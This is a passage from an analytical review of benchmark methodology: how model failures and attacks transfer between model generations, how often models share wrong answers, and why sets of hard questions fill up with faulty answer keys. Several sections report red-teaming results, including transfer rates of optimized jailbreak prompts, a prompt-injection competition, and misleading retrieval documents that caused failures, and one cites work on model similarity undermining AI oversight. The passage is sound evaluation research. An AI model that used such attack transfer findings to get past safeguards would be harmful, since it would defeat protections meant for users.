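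The built-in asymmetry explains some differences among the low figures. Gemma 4 gave harmful replies to at most 2.8 percent of the attacks aimed at older generations, while Gemma 1 did so for 4.7 to 7.9 percent. The asymmetry doesn't explain the large drop when attacks move to a different generation. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because a search keeps attacks that happened to work on its target, even if they wouldn't work again. Most of the rest is probably because the attacks closely fit the generation they were aimed at.

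These results depend more on how failure is defined than on which model is tested. An earlier version of the study counted every reply that wasn't a refusal as a failure. By that measure, 44 to 52 percent of attacks transferred to Gemma 1 and Gemma 3, and 14 to 18 percent to Gemma 4, but a judge found most of those replies harmless. Comparing transfer rates across safety studies therefore requires checking how each one defines failure.

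Transfer can also vary widely within one study. In *Usability as a Weapon* (2026), researchers wrote programming tasks whose ordinary-sounding requirements lead a model to produce insecure code. They then tried the tasks that had worked on DeepSeek-V3.2 on other models. One type of task succeeded more than 87 percent of the time on every other model, while tasks that relied on constraints on how to write the code succeeded 5 to 16 percent of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the original target for both types, so its overall strength can't explain the gap. The researchers think models understand a program's purpose in much the same way but respond differently to instructions about style.

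The high figure needs some caution because the researchers counted a case as a success if at least one of its tasks worked on the second model. If a case had five tasks, each with an independent 30 percent chance of working, at least one would work 83 percent of the time.

One way to separate shared weaknesses from general difficulty is to predict a model's failures from those of other models. *FailureScope* (2026) hid one model's results and predicted them either from what most other models did or from the results of the single most similar model. The predictions were scored by AUC, the chance that a question the model failed gets a higher predicted risk than one it passed. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Predictions from the majority scored 0.74, and those from the most similar model scored 0.88.

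The majority's results mostly reflect how hard a question is for everyone, so the improvement from 0.74 to 0.88 suggests that similar models also share more specific weaknesses. Some of the tested models are closely related, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, so the improvement may be smaller for models from unrelated families. Predictions were also much worse for older open models with few recorded results, and no better than guessing for one of them, Yi-34B.

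### Stronger models

When the questions come from a shared pool, the two models' failure rates limit upward transfer. If a small model fails 80 percent of the pool and a large one fails 20 percent, the large model can fail at most a quarter of the questions that the small one failed. A high upward transfer rate therefore means that the supposedly stronger model fails questions in the pool nearly as often as the weaker one.

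In *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal took 15 prompts that had beaten Llama 3.1 8B and tried them on a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. The larger model was also the main author of the prompts and one of the three judges that confirmed the original failures, so the experiment doesn't show that a small model can write prompts that beat a large one.

The transfer rate is also weak evidence that the small model's failures predict the large one's. For each of the 45 starting prompts, the 8B model failed at least one of the first five altered versions, and for nine in ten of the reasoning and tool-use prompts it failed the first. When a model fails nearly every prompt, keeping only the ones it fails hardly changes the set. The transfer rate is then close to the larger model's ordinary failure rate on altered prompts, which Khandelwal didn't measure.

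The prompts that transferred best contained ambiguous or conflicting demands. One starting prompt requires a summary in exactly three sentences and also a detailed explanation, and a longer answer counts as a failure. Models of any size may fail a prompt like this because the demands are hard to reconcile. Khandelwal concludes that the prompts expose general patterns of behavior, but flaws in the prompts may have caused some of the failures.

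Better measurements come from attacks on safety. In *JailBound* (2026), researchers optimized jailbreak prompts against Qwen2.5-14B, a mid-sized open model, then tried them unchanged on other models. The prompts succeeded on average 20.8 percent of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5 percent against GPT-4.1 and 36.2 percent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates were higher for two smaller models, at 41.2 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and 43.9 percent for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma.

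Each model received the same set of prompts, so the differences in results mainly reflect how vulnerable each one is. The upward transfer rates are low, as expected from the arithmetic, but far from zero. Some of the original prompts may have worked without any optimization, so these figures are an upper limit on what optimizing against Qwen contributed.

In the prompt injection competition, attacks that had beaten one model seldom worked on a robust one. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Claude Opus 4.5, and 1 percent worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5, though they succeeded 25 to 64 percent of the time on more vulnerable models. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 worked on Opus 4.5 1 to 5 percent of the time.

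At the other extreme, an attack on systems that look up documents before answering carried over from a weak old model to much newer ones. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026), researchers wrote misleading documents that caused Llama-2-7B to fail without openly refusing to answer, then tested the same documents on other models.

| Tested model | Share of documents that caused a failure |
|---|---|
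| Mistral-7B | 92.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 86.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 67.0% |

All four percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 91, so the test probably used 91 documents. In that case, the interval for GPT-4.1 mini is 57 to 76 percent.

The order of the models is unsurprising, but the last two figures are surprisingly high. Both newer models seem almost as vulnerable as Llama-2-7B, even though they are far more capable. A likely reason is that the model in this kind of system is meant to rely on the documents it receives, so greater ability offers little protection when a document is misleading. Measuring how often the same models fail with ordinary documents would show how much of the effect comes from the attack.

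A small model's failures may show what kinds of question to write for a larger one, even when the individual questions don't carry over. *CritICL* (2026) sorted the errors of weak and strong models into types and compared how common each type was. Within a model family, the most common types ranked in much the same order for weak and strong models, although their frequencies differed. Several weak models combined predicted the strong model's mix of errors better than any single weak model. The match between families was much weaker, so a small Llama model's errors are a better guide to a large Llama model than to a GPT model.

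## What it shows when several models fail the same question

When several models fail the same valid question, the question may simply be hard, in which case it measures general ability. The models may instead share a specific defect, such as a false belief or a faulty method, which developers can look for and fix. Or the models may coincidentally fail for different reasons, in which case their failures don't predict what the next model will do.

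These explanations predict different patterns of joint failures, which are questions that both models in a pair fail. "Chance" in the table is the product of the two models' failure rates.

| Explanation | Joint failures in a pool of mixed difficulty | Joint failures among equally hard questions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is hard | More than chance | About chance | Mostly scatter |
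| The models share a defect | More than chance | More than chance | Mostly coincide |
| Each model has its own reason | About chance | About chance | Mostly scatter |

### Same failure rate, different causes

Suppose three models each take two sets of 100 questions and fail 60 in each set. One set contains long multiplications, all about equally hard. The other contains questions with a false premise, such as what year two countries signed a treaty that never existed.

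On the multiplication questions, the models make mistakes in different places. Any two of them fail about 36 of the same questions and all three fail about 22, but their wrong answers differ. On the false-premise questions, all three fail the same 55, and on most of these they name the same year. Inventing the same year is much stronger evidence of a common defect than accepting the same false premise, which is almost the only way to fail such a question.

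When two models give the same wrong answer, the match means more if many wrong answers were plausible. A long multiplication has thousands, so two models making independent errors will almost never match. On a multiple-choice question with four options, two models guessing at random among the three wrong ones will match a third of the time.

The number of joint failures is separate evidence, which a correlation can summarize:

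correlation = (P(both fail) − P(A fails) × P(B fails)) / √(P(A fails) × P(A succeeds) × P(B fails) × P(B succeeds))

For the multiplications this is (0.36 − 0.36) / 0.24, or zero. For the false premises it is (0.55 − 0.36) / 0.24, or about 0.8. If the questions within each set are equally hard, difficulty can't explain the 19 extra joint failures.

Models do invent the same things. In *Shared Imagination* (2024), Zhou, Xiong and colleagues had 13 models write multiple-choice questions about made-up concepts and mark one option as correct. Real knowledge couldn't help, yet models picked the marked option 54 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. This rose to 86 percent when the model writing the question had first written a paragraph about the concept, even though the answering model never saw the paragraph. The marked option in those questions was often the longest, but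 always choosing the longest would have scored below 86 percent. The researchers tried 340 of the questions and did much worse than the models.

### Fixed solvers and models from the same lab

In *The Token Games*, a model might fail an opponent's puzzle only because of its own quirks. To check this, Henniger and Poesia gave the puzzles from all the duels to three fixed solvers, Qwen3.8 27B, Grok 4 Fast and GPT-5.4 Nano, without the history of the duel. For each of the 18 models that wrote puzzles, they compared how often the solvers failed its puzzles with how often its opponents had. The rank correlation between the two failure rates was 0.87 to 0.98 for the individual solvers and 0.99 for their average.

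Models whose puzzles stumped their opponents also stumped solvers that weren't playing against them, which suggests that the puzzles were difficult rather than suited to one opponent's quirks. The three solvers had the most trouble with puzzles that are hard by design. They solved 36 percent of those built on HMAC, a hash-based method of authenticating messages.

But the correlations compare averages over hundreds of puzzles, so two solvers could each fail 30 percent of an author's puzzles without failing any of the same ones. A defect common to all models would also produce high correlations, because authors whose puzzles happened to exploit it would beat both opponents and fixed solvers. Since a puzzle counts only as solved or unsolved, the failure rates don't show whether the wrong answers matched.

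Henniger and Poesia also tested whether models do better on puzzles from their own lab. Their regression controlled for the overall strength of the model that wrote the puzzle and the model that tried to solve it, and included a term for pairs from the same lab. The odds of solving a same-lab puzzle were 1.03 times the odds for other puzzles, a difference of about half a percentage point in the solve rate. When they shuffled the lab labels, an effect at least this large appeared 87 percent of the time.

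So there is no sign that familiarity with a sibling model's style helps a solver. The result is much weaker evidence about shared blind spots, because an author model with the same defect as the solver would often get its own sample solution wrong and lose the round before the solver's answer mattered. Familiarity and shared weaknesses would also push the odds in opposite directions, so their effects could cancel out.

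### How often models give the same wrong answer

Multiple-choice tests allow a direct comparison of wrong answers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used the stored answers from two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong option on questions that both had failed.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random guessing |
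|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

On Helm, two models from the same company agreed about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 14 points more often. On Hugging Face, accuracy added about 5 points, a shared company 7 and a shared architecture 8.

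The link with accuracy is worrying for anyone who hopes frontier models will catch one another's mistakes. Faulty questions may explain part of the link, though. As models improve, wrong answer keys cause a growing share of their apparent failures, and good models agree on those questions because they all answer correctly.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are usually right will agree often even if they have nothing else in common, so the measure, called CAPA, removes this expected agreement:

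CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models choose the same option, computed from the probabilities they assign to every option and averaged over all questions. Expected agreement is the agreement that would result if each model had its actual accuracy but spread its errors evenly over the wrong options. For two models that are each right 80 percent of the time on four-option questions, expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 65 percent. If they actually agree on 75 percent, CAPA is about 0.28.

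Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in the same group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy but was only slightly higher on harder questions, so they concluded that question difficulty doesn't explain the trend.

Agreement on a letter can be misleading. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) gave 24 models the same 500 questions four times, moving the options to new letters each time. After overall skill, the strongest pattern in the results followed the letter of the correct answer rather than the question's content. Much of this pattern came from one small model, Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "A" 81 percent of the time. When Ali counted a question as correct only if a model got it right in all four orders, little shared structure remained, and most of that seemed to come from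 pairs of nearly identical models. The test could easily have missed a moderate effect, but it shows why researchers should shuffle the options before concluding that models that choose the same letter share a belief.

Models that fail the same question sometimes choose the same wrong option more often than their individual preferences among the options would predict. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku both failed 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them (67 percent). Their individual preferences predicted a match 31 percent of the time.

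Shared errors can also make a majority vote wrong when one of the models is right. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3 percent, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, though some of those answers were lucky guesses.

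When answers are numbers, researchers can see whether models err in the same direction. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), researchers asked models for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. The errors of different models correlated at 0.37 to 0.60 across four data sets. The researchers flagged 5.5 percent of the reference answers as possibly wrong, but removing these barely changed the shared error.

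Models seem to agree even more when they make forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier work. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because every sensible forecaster misses in the same direction when an unlikely event happens. This applies to people too, but the human figures come from different questions.

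### How much of this is just difficulty

Neither random guessing nor CAPA accounts for some questions being harder than others, or some wrong options being more tempting. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalyzed the leaderboard data with a formula that resembles the Rasch model and estimates a difficulty for every answer option. Much of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

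Jo and colleagues also showed that the formula's measure of difficulty depends on which models are included, so that result doesn't settle the matter in favor of difficulty. When they fitted the formula to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared to have almost no errors in common beyond what difficulty predicted. As they added other companies' models, the correlation among OpenAI's models reappeared. With only one family in the data, "difficult" means "difficult for OpenAI's models", so the formula counts any defect they share as difficulty.

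The same problem arises in the thought experiment. If the three models were the only ones available, the 55 false-premise questions they all failed would look like the hardest in the set. Jo and colleagues proved that a sufficiently flexible model of difficulty and ability can explain away any pattern of joint failures. If every existing model has the same defect, testing more of them can't show whether a question is hard or only triggers that defect. Telling the two apart requires a different kind of solver, such as people. People did well on the questions GPT-4 wrote for itself, which is good evidence that most of those questions weren't hard in general.

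Defects that only some models share are easier to detect. On Hugging Face, where the models were more varied, Jo and colleagues found two clusters that matched the models' origins better than their skill in particular subjects.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, studied 38 newer models on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often wrong answers to a question coincide, so that a wrong option that models commonly choose doesn't count as a similarity specific to the pair. They also compared how the two models write by checking whether a file-compression program shrank their replies to unrelated prompts more when it compressed them together than separately.

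Pairs of models that wrote less alike shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, even after adjustment for the models' accuracy and for similarity in meaning. The average correlation was modest, at −0.22. The general difficulty of the questions can't easily explain this, because it is the same for every pair. Tieman and Markou formed groups of five models that wrote differently from one another. Under majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for other equally capable groups.

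The clearest example of a shared defect comes from programming, where researchers can find the faulty step in the code. For *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had coding agents write a missile-defense program in Pascal, Python or Rust from a fixed specification. They then ran a million random inputs through the 48 programs that had passed a short screening test. At least two programs failed on 429 of the inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

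The code showed that many programs made the same mistake, so a few difficult inputs alone don't explain that excess. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, these programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, but a much smaller circle can contain the points when they form a long, flat triangle. The mistake appeared in all three programming languages and in programs by several companies' agents. Yet 27 of the 48 programs never failed, so the task wasn't beyond coding agents in general. Other faults, such as a wrong formula for a radius, looked more like separate slips.

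### Where shared errors come from

Shared architecture can't be the whole explanation, because people make shared errors too. In a 1986 experiment that Ron and colleagues repeated with agents, 27 human programmers worked separately from the same specification, and their programs also failed on the same inputs more often than they would have by chance. Many of those faults involved geometry as well.

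Shared training data is the most natural explanation when several models make the same factual error. Models reproduce mistakes in the text they learn from, as *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes, and developers use much of the same text. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) asked four models ten yes-or-no questions about each of 300 writing systems. All four were wrong on 172 of the 3,000 questions, which shared training data could explain. But each question had only two possible answers, so whenever all four models were wrong, they had to give the same answer.

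An experiment on metaphors also points to pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, added one metaphor on each of five topics to the later training data of Llama 3.1 8B. If the metaphor used an image the model already favored, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the model's new metaphors on the topic. The model adopted an unusual image, such as time as a sandwich, only when the data contained five to seven copies of the example. Later training therefore mostly amplified existing preferences. The experiment used one small model and measured how similar its metaphors were, not whether it made errors, so it supports the training-data explanation only indirectly.

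*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) raises the risk that models may also become alike by training on one another's outputs. The evidence is circumstantial. Zhou and colleagues asked models questions about made-up concepts and found that those from before ChatGPT, including the fairly large GPT-NeoX 20B, couldn't guess the answers marked correct. The newer and smaller Mistral 7B could, even without the training that turns a model into an assistant. Newer web text contains much more writing by models, which might explain the difference, but newer models are also better in other ways. A proper test would train two copies of a model, one with and one without text from other models, and compare their errors.

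Shared architecture has the weakest support as an explanation for shared failures. Kim and colleagues found an 8-point effect, but it is hard to interpret because models with the same architecture often start from the same trained model and so share its training data. Goel and colleagues found that even using Mamba, a design quite unlike the usual transformer, may not be enough to make a model's mistakes different.

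Tokenization is a plausible cause of spelling and letter-counting errors. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* points out that reasoning models count letters correctly, so tokenization doesn't make those errors inevitable.

### Defects that the author shares

A question-writing model that has the same defect as the tested model may never write the question that reveals it. If it treats the nonexistent treaty as real, it is unlikely to write a trick question about it. It might still write a question about when the treaty was signed, but it would put the invented year in the answer key, and a tested model that gave the same year would get full credit. A verifier model with the same defect would approve both the question and the answer.

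Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how often two models accept the same false claim. Rearranging the correlation formula gives the share of false claims that both accept:

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + correlation × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two models' error rates on false claims. Researchers read the verdicts of 15 open models from their internal activity and found that errors correlated at 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 between families. But choosing models from different families hardly changed the share of false claims that both models accepted. It fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one way of reading the verdicts and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

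The formula shows why a question author's accuracy can matter more than whether it comes from a different model family. Suppose the author and the tested model each accept 10 percent of false claims, and the author's judgments serve as the answer key. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 4.2 percent of false claims, so the key marks 42 percent of the tested model's errors as correct. With an author from another family and a correlation of 0.26, that share is still 33 percent. If that author accepts only 3 percent of false claims, the share falls to 16 percent.

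Checks for contradictions, which Gorbett and colleagues also tested, can find some of these errors without an answer key. If a model labels both "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72" as true, one of its answers must be wrong. But a model that gets both claims wrong passes the check. Consistency tests of forecasts have the same limit, because forecasts can be consistent with each other and all be wrong.

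A model can write questions about a weakness it shares with the models being tested if it gets evidence of that weakness from an outside source. GPT-4 did this with its counting questions after researchers showed it its own failures.

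## Whether the questions are sound

Every model can also fail a question because the question is faulty. A set of questions chosen because models fail them will therefore contain a much higher proportion of faulty ones than the full set the author wrote.

### Why hard sets fill up with faulty questions

Suppose a model writes 1,000 questions, and 2 percent of them are invalid and defeat everyone. Of the other 980, 3 percent are so hard that they defeat everyone too. Nobody solves the 20 invalid questions or about 29 of the valid ones, so about 40 percent of the unsolved questions are invalid. As a formula, with e for the invalid share of all questions and h for the share of valid questions that defeat every model:

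invalid share of unsolved questions = e / (e + (1 − e) × h)

| Valid questions that defeat every model | Invalid share of unsolved questions, if 2% of all questions are invalid |
|---|---|
| 30% | 6% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 3% | 40% |
| 1% | 67% |

As models improve, they solve more of the valid questions, but the invalid ones stay unsolved. Invalid questions therefore make up a growing share of those left unsolved, even if the model writing the questions makes no more mistakes than before.

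Invalid questions also inflate the transfer rate. Suppose 40 percent of the questions that one target failed are invalid, and a second model is marked wrong on all of those and on half of the valid ones. The measured transfer rate is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50, or 70 percent, when the true rate is 50 percent. In practice the distortion is usually smaller, because a model sometimes makes the same mistake as the answer key or reads an ambiguous question the way its author meant it.

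Benchmark builders apply this kind of filter on purpose. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the hard version of a science test called CritPt leaves out 30 of the 70 problems because seven frontier models had solved them in all five attempts. Dropping these problems saves effort, since they no longer separate the models. But seven models are unlikely to match a wrong answer key in all 35 attempts, so nearly all the faulty problems, if there are any, would be among the remaining 40. They would make up about 1.75 times as large a share of the hard version as of the full test.

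### Errors in tests written by experts

Humanity's Last Exam shows that questions written by people have the same problem. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Humanity's Last Exam*) collected the questions from specialists and deliberately looked for ones that frontier models would fail (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, then audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with one of its agents and some independent experts. It found that published research directly contradicted about 30 percent of the official answers and supported about 50 percent, while the remaining 20 percent depended on interpretation.

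Ríos traces the errors to how the questions were selected. Models could fail a question because it was hard or because its answer key was wrong, and the screening couldn't separate the two cases. Human review was supposed to separate them, but The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that experts spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to fully check its accuracy.

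The true error rate is disputed. In their own audit, Phan and colleagues had several experts check each question in a similar group and put the rate of disagreement with the official answers at 18 percent, or 25 percent if a single dissenting expert is enough to flag a question. Part of the gap between the two audits therefore comes from how many experts must object before a question counts as wrong. Either rate is high enough to matter when a model's score changes by a few points.

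FutureHouse responded by releasing a smaller, vetted set of the biology and chemistry questions. The exam's makers later issued HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis describes as a cleaned and refined version made with input from research communities. The disputed answers probably prompted the cleaning. HLE-Diamond has 500 reasoning questions and 500 knowledge questions, and this even split helps testers see whether a model reasons badly or just lacks facts. A higher score on HLE-Diamond than on the original exam doesn't by itself show progress, because the questions are different.

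More careful vetting doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems in FrontierMath, but in May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. After a human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported correcting 135 problems and removing 12, together 42 percent of the original set. Earlier estimates of the error rate had been 7 to 10 percent, according to Value The Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*.

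The errors probably went unnoticed for so long because the problems were hard. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, models solved less than 2 percent of it, so they produced few correct answers that could have contradicted a wrong answer key. Epoch AI took the low score as evidence of a substantial gap between AI and mathematicians. That was reasonable, since faults in a third of the problems can't explain a score that low, though they would have limited even a perfect solver to about 67 percent.

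### Checking answers by running code

*The Token Games* rejected 28.2 percent of its puzzles because the solution supplied by the model that wrote the puzzle failed when the code was run. Henniger and Poesia found that these models often made arithmetic mistakes or misjudged how Python would treat a value. The check can reject a solvable puzzle because its sample solution is wrong, but it never accepts a puzzle that has no solution.

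This removes the selection problem, because if every accepted puzzle is solvable, so are the unsolved ones, however few there are. The opponent, or the author trying again without its notes, solved 95 percent of the accepted puzzles. The other 5 percent, about 460 puzzles, came mainly from the strongest authors. Each of these puzzles has a solution that is known to work, whereas in most tests a question that nobody can answer is suspect.

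Running the code shows that an answer satisfies it, but not that the code matches the question its author meant to ask, which is how the number 1 could solve an encryption puzzle. In *The Token Games*, such a mismatch affects only the difficulty, because the code is the whole question. When a question also has a description in words, the description and the code can disagree, as they did with the misstated temperature rule in the *Environment Duels* game.

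### Checking answers with another model

Most questions can't be checked by running them. In *MathDuels*, GPT-5.4 acts as the verifier whenever a solver's answer differs from the author's. Xu and colleagues give it the problem, the author's answer, and each distinct answer from the solvers with its reasoning. It decides whether the problem has a single well-defined answer and, if so, picks the correct one from the list, which may not be the author's. Comparing finished arguments is usually easier than solving a problem, so a verifier can sometimes judge problems it couldn't solve.

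GPT-5.4 excluded 11 of 570 problems, or 1.9 percent. To test its judgment, Xu and colleagues reran the check on 414 problems with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which made the same decision to keep or exclude on 97.5 percent of them. This offers limited reassurance because exclusions are rare. If each verifier had excluded 2 percent of the problems at random, they would still have agreed on about 96 percent. The two models disagreed on about ten problems. If each had excluded 11 of the 414, for instance, they would have shared only six exclusions. Xu and colleagues don't say how many Gemini excluded.

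The verifiers agreed much better on the answers. They chose different answers to only two of the problems they both kept, and a manual check showed that each verifier was wrong once. Both mistakes disappeared when the researchers ran each verifier two more times and took the majority answer.

A bigger concern is that GPT-5.4 was also a contestant. If it repeats a mistake as verifier that it made as solver, it will replace a correct answer key with its own wrong answer. Gemini was a contestant too, so it isn't a neutral second opinion. The two known mistakes are too few to have changed the rankings much, but such mistakes are most likely on the hardest problems, which matter most for an author's rating.

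The procedure also has two limitations. The verifier can choose only among the answers it is given, so it can't correct the answer key if the author and all the solvers are wrong. And when every solver agrees with the author, nobody checks the problem, so if they all made the same mistake, the question is counted as easy.

### Checking answers with people

Before people wrote reference answers for GPT-4's questions, Chen and colleagues dropped 565 of the 2,400, or 24 percent. Some strayed from the weakness they were supposed to test. Others, such as a request to combine the names of two research centers at Stanford in alphabetical order, had too many acceptable answers. Many of the dropped questions were reasonable requests that couldn't be graded fairly against an answer key, so the 24 percent is not an error rate like the others.

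Four annotators then wrote the reference answers with GPT-4's help. These answers averaged 49 tokens, compared with 78 for GPT-4's own replies, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that the annotators corrected most of the replies. This is weak evidence, because people can shorten a reply without checking it. The trained annotators' score of about 92 percent is better evidence. Their answers contradicted the reference answers on at most about 8 percent of the questions in their sample, and some of those contradictions were probably the annotators' own mistakes.

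Human review works here because most of the questions are easy for a careful person. Harder questions need reviewers with expertise and time, and Humanity's Last Exam shows that errors get through when reviewers have too little time.

Even with a good answer key, a test needs a good grader. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 to grade the other models, and its grading had an F1 score of around 90 out of 100. The F1 score accounts for both false alarms and misses.

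### Building a question up from its answer

An author can start with an easy question whose answer is known and make it harder in small steps, checking each one, instead of writing a hard question and then looking for mistakes. Patel, Reddy and Bahdanau (2025) call their version of this method CHASE in *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation*.

GPT-4o-mini starts with a grade-school math problem, such as one whose answer is that Jack has 4 pens. It then writes a continuation in which Jill has three times as many pens as Jack, and asks how many she has. The combined problem never states that Jack has 4 pens, so a solver has to work that out before reaching the answer, 12. GPT-4o-mini can repeat this until the problem has up to eight steps. Two other models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, solve each new step on its own, and GPT-4o-mini discards the step if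 either gets a different answer. Checking a long problem this way only requires them to solve single steps that are well within their ability.

CHASE uses the same idea for two other kinds of test. For questions about documents, GPT-4o writes an answer with several parts, scatters the parts across documents, and adds passages that are similar but irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini checks that each part of the answer is present and that the added passages are irrelevant to the question. For programming, GPT-4o-mini writes small functions and then a larger one that uses several of them, and the pipeline keeps the task only if the code passes its tests.

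Patel and colleagues checked 100 questions from each set by hand. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score on all three sets.

| Set | Questions | Author | Author's score | Best score | Faulty questions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 671 | GPT-4o | 55.3% | 63.2% | 6 |
| Programming | 500 | GPT-4o-mini | 18.8% | 38.2% | 3 |
| Math | 500 | GPT-4o-mini | 48.4% | 65.4% | 7 |

The models that wrote the questions failed many of them, which was the aim. GPT-4o-mini's scores are low partly because Patel and colleagues discarded many of the questions it answered correctly. When they simply prompted a model to make grade-school math problems more complex, 34 of 100 had errors, and the three models they tested scored between 82 and 89 percent. Building the problems step by step therefore made them harder and sounder. With samples of 100, the 95 percent intervals for the error rates in math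 are 3 to 14 percent for the step-by-step method and 25 to 44 percent for simple prompting, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

Seven percent is still a lot of faulty problems for a hard test. Gemini 1.5 Pro failed 34.6 percent of the math problems, so if it failed all the faulty ones, they made up a fifth of its failures. The models tested are from 2024. A current model would probably solve nearly all the valid problems, so most of its failures would be on faulty ones.

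Filtering for difficulty may account for much of the error rate. Patel and colleagues had about 1,500 math problems before they discarded most of those that GPT-4o-mini could solve. If 7 percent of the final 500 are faulty, that is 35 problems. If the filter removed no faulty problems, the original rate was about 2.3 percent (35 in 1,500), and filtering roughly tripled it.

The faults in the document questions are particularly unfair to good solvers. The reference answer sometimes omits a relevant point that appears in the documents. A model that finds the point is then marked wrong for including it, while a less thorough model gets full credit.

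### When the author is stronger than every checker

Patel and colleagues suggest a further check using models that didn't help write the questions and won't be tested on them. They would keep a question if at least two of these models match the answer key and the others don't agree on a different answer, and drop it if most of the models agree on a different answer. People would review the questions on which every model gives a different answer and none matches the key.

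This removes many errors, but it can't confirm that a question is sound if none of the checking models can solve it. If the author is stronger than all of them, they can't tell its best questions from its mistakes, because they don't reach the author's answer in either case. Discarding all such questions would limit the test to what weaker models can do, but keeping them all would let in the author's errors. Each of the available checks can solve part of this problem.

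| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | The answer follows from a statement written in formal language | Whether that statement matches the question in words |
| Planted answer | At least one answer works | Whether there are others, and whether finding one takes useful skill |
| Independent agreement | Several solvers reach the same answer | Whether they share a mistake |
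| Expert review | The question makes sense to someone who knows the field | Whether the answer is right, if it is beyond the expert |

Formal proof is the best option where it is available, because a computer can check a proof line by line, even if no person could have found it, and nobody needs to know the answer in advance. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a test of 68 open problems in which a model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs. Epoch AI has since listed 17 of the problems as solved.

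An author could use the same method by attaching a Lean proof of its answer to each question. A weaker checker would then only have to compare the formal statement with the question in words, which is much easier than solving the problem but still leaves room for mistakes. AI translated 18 of the 68 conjectures into Lean. These translations passed an initial review, but Epoch AI warns that they may contain errors. Formal proof is also of little use for questions about history, medicine or law.

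When models agree on an answer, their agreement can be strong evidence that it is correct, at least on familiar material. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports on a study by Liang Yue and Eric Vance, who gave 12 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 5,406 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. Of 69 disputed questions, 63 had a wrong answer key, and the models' shared answer was correct in 61 cases.

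The same agreement would be much weaker evidence of a wrong key on questions at the limit of the models' ability. Suppose that 2 percent of the keys in an easy test are wrong, and that the checkers all find the right answer to 80 percent of the questions and share a wrong answer on 0.2 percent. When they agree with each other against the key, they are right 89 percent of the time. Suppose instead that a strong author writes a very hard test with 10 percent of its keys wrong, and that the checkers all find the right answer 5 percent of the time and share a wrong one 5 percent of the time. They are then right only 10 percent of the time when they agree against the key, so changing the key to match them would usually introduce an error.

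Experts can judge whether a question is clear and worth asking, which a proof can't show. But an expert who is weaker than the question's author may reject a correct answer because it looks wrong. In the review of Humanity's Last Exam by Phan and colleagues, the difference between 18 and 25 percent comes from questions that one expert disputed but the panel as a whole did not. Experts probably do better when they check a specific suspected flaw, as in the FrontierMath review, where AI flagged possible errors and people confirmed or rejected them. But the model looking for flaws must be strong enough to find them, and it may overlook its own mistakes if it also wrote the questions.

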